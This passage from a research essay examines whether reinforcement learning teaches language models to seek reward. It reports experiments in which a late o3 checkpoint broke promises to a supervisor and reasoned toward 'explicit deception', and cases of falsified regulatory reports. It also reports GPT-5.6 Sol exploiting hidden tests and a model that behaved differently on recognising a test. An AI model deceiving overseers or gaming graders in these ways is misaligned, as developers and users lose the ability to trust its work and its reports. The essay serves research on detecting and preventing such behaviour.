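They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, while the way they resolved conflicts between other parties, such as users and the law, changed much less. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others.

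Another test made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete the work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
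| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. In one transcript, again picked by hand, its reasoning noted that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure and described the plan as "explicit deception", but the model went ahead. The results were similar in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

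Rewarding particular hacks may encourage reward-seeking in general. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for a hacking version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose less, from 2 points to 15.

The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The difference from the o3 result could come from the model, its training or the details of the replication.

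Reward-seeking is a harder problem for the specification account than an ordinary loophole. When the grader is right, a model that aims to satisfy the grader earns full reward, and so does a model that aims to do what the user asked. Training can't favour one over the other, however accurate the reward is. The difference appears only when a later grader makes a mistake or when there is no grader.

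### Why varied training might make this worse

*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Suppose a learner has two habits for each kind of task. One is specific to that kind of task and starts with a strength of 99. The other, pleasing the grader, is shared by all tasks and starts with a strength of 1. The learner uses each habit in proportion to its strength. Both always earn full reward, and each attempt adds one point of strength, split between the two habits according to how likely each was. (A policy gradient method would also compare each reward with the average, which this example ignores.) After 1,000 attempts, divided evenly among the kinds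 of task, the result is roughly:

| Kinds of task | Attempts that rely on pleasing the grader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 60% |

Every task strengthens the shared habit, but a specific habit gets stronger only from its own task. The reward is the same in every row, so it can't explain why the rows differ.

The starting strengths also matter, because if the shared habit had started at zero, it would have stayed there however varied the tasks were. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Two developers could therefore use the same reward function and end up with models that cheat for different reasons, or with one that doesn't cheat.

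Most arguments about why traits spread during training are still qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework that quantifies training pressures so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

### What cheating rates leave open

Outsiders usually see only how often a finished model cheats. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with one of its agent set-ups. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

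A rate like this doesn't identify the cause, because a finished model is the product of its original training text, reinforcement learning and any safety training. A high rate could come from any of these stages. A low rate could mean the developer closed the loopholes in its rewards, or that later training suppressed a habit the model had learned from them.

It could also mean that the model recognised the test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the prompt openly stated conflicting preferences, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code in the style users preferred. A model like that might look honest in a test and behave differently elsewhere.

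Two models that cheat at the same rate may need different fixes. Suppose each special-cases tests in half its runs, one out of habit and the other because it expects the grader to reward a pass. If both come to believe that the grader now penalises special-casing, only the second has a reason to stop. An experiment like Højmark and colleagues' could tell the two models apart even though their cheating rates are the same.

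### Permitted, taught or preventable

Defenders of the specification account can accept most of this evidence. Turner's argument concerns what a learner wants, and the account doesn't depend on the learner wanting anything. The perfect-labels experiment began with an instruction that encouraged cheating. And a model that tries to please its grader does little harm as long as the grader is right.

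This is a reasonable defence, but "the reward explains the cheat" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence:

- *The reward permitted the cheat.* The cheat scored at least as high as honest work. Ng's test can establish this without any training.
- *The reward taught the cheat.* Rewarding it during training made it more common. Showing this takes a comparison of the model before and after training, and preferably a second run in which cheating earns nothing.
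- *A better reward would have prevented the cheat.* The same training with a corrected reward would have produced a model that didn't cheat. This also takes a second training run.

A reward can accept a cheat without training the learner to use it. Rai and colleagues' single-database reward accepted answers copied from a stored table, but copying became rarer during training because other approaches earned more reward. SpecBench's visible tests accepted a compiler that had memorised the answers, but the test scores guided a search and were not used as a training reward.

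A successful repair to the reward also doesn't prove that the original reward taught the cheat. A model might pick up a habit of special-casing tests from the human-written code in its original training text, and a new penalty might then suppress it. In that case, the original reward would have failed to discourage the cheating but wouldn't have taught it.

The answers vary from case to case:

| Case | Did the reward permit it? | Did the reward teach it? | Would a better reward have prevented it? |
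|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's bushy plan for the purchases query | Yes | Yes | Yes; −log₁₀(cost) ranks the plans correctly |
| Hacking after training on perfect labels | No | No, but training reinforced reasoning about the tests | Perhaps, if it also judged the reasoning |
| Promises broken by the late o3 checkpoint | Unknown for the original training | Training made the model more sensitive to the grader | Uncertain, because pleasing an accurate grader also pays |
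| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's evaluation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Researchers who control the training can directly test ways of preventing reward hacking. *Steering RL training* compares ways of reducing it in an environment with a known loophole. Its baseline is a model trained without the loophole, and an intervention succeeds if the model hacks no more than the baseline and performs at least as well. The baseline shows how much hacking remains when training doesn't reward it. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a commercial model, because they can't repeat its training.

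It may also be possible to prevent cheating without improving the reward. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) use a monitor to flag suspected hacks during training. Without lowering the reward for these attempts, they confine what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which they delete when training ends. In their experiments, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.
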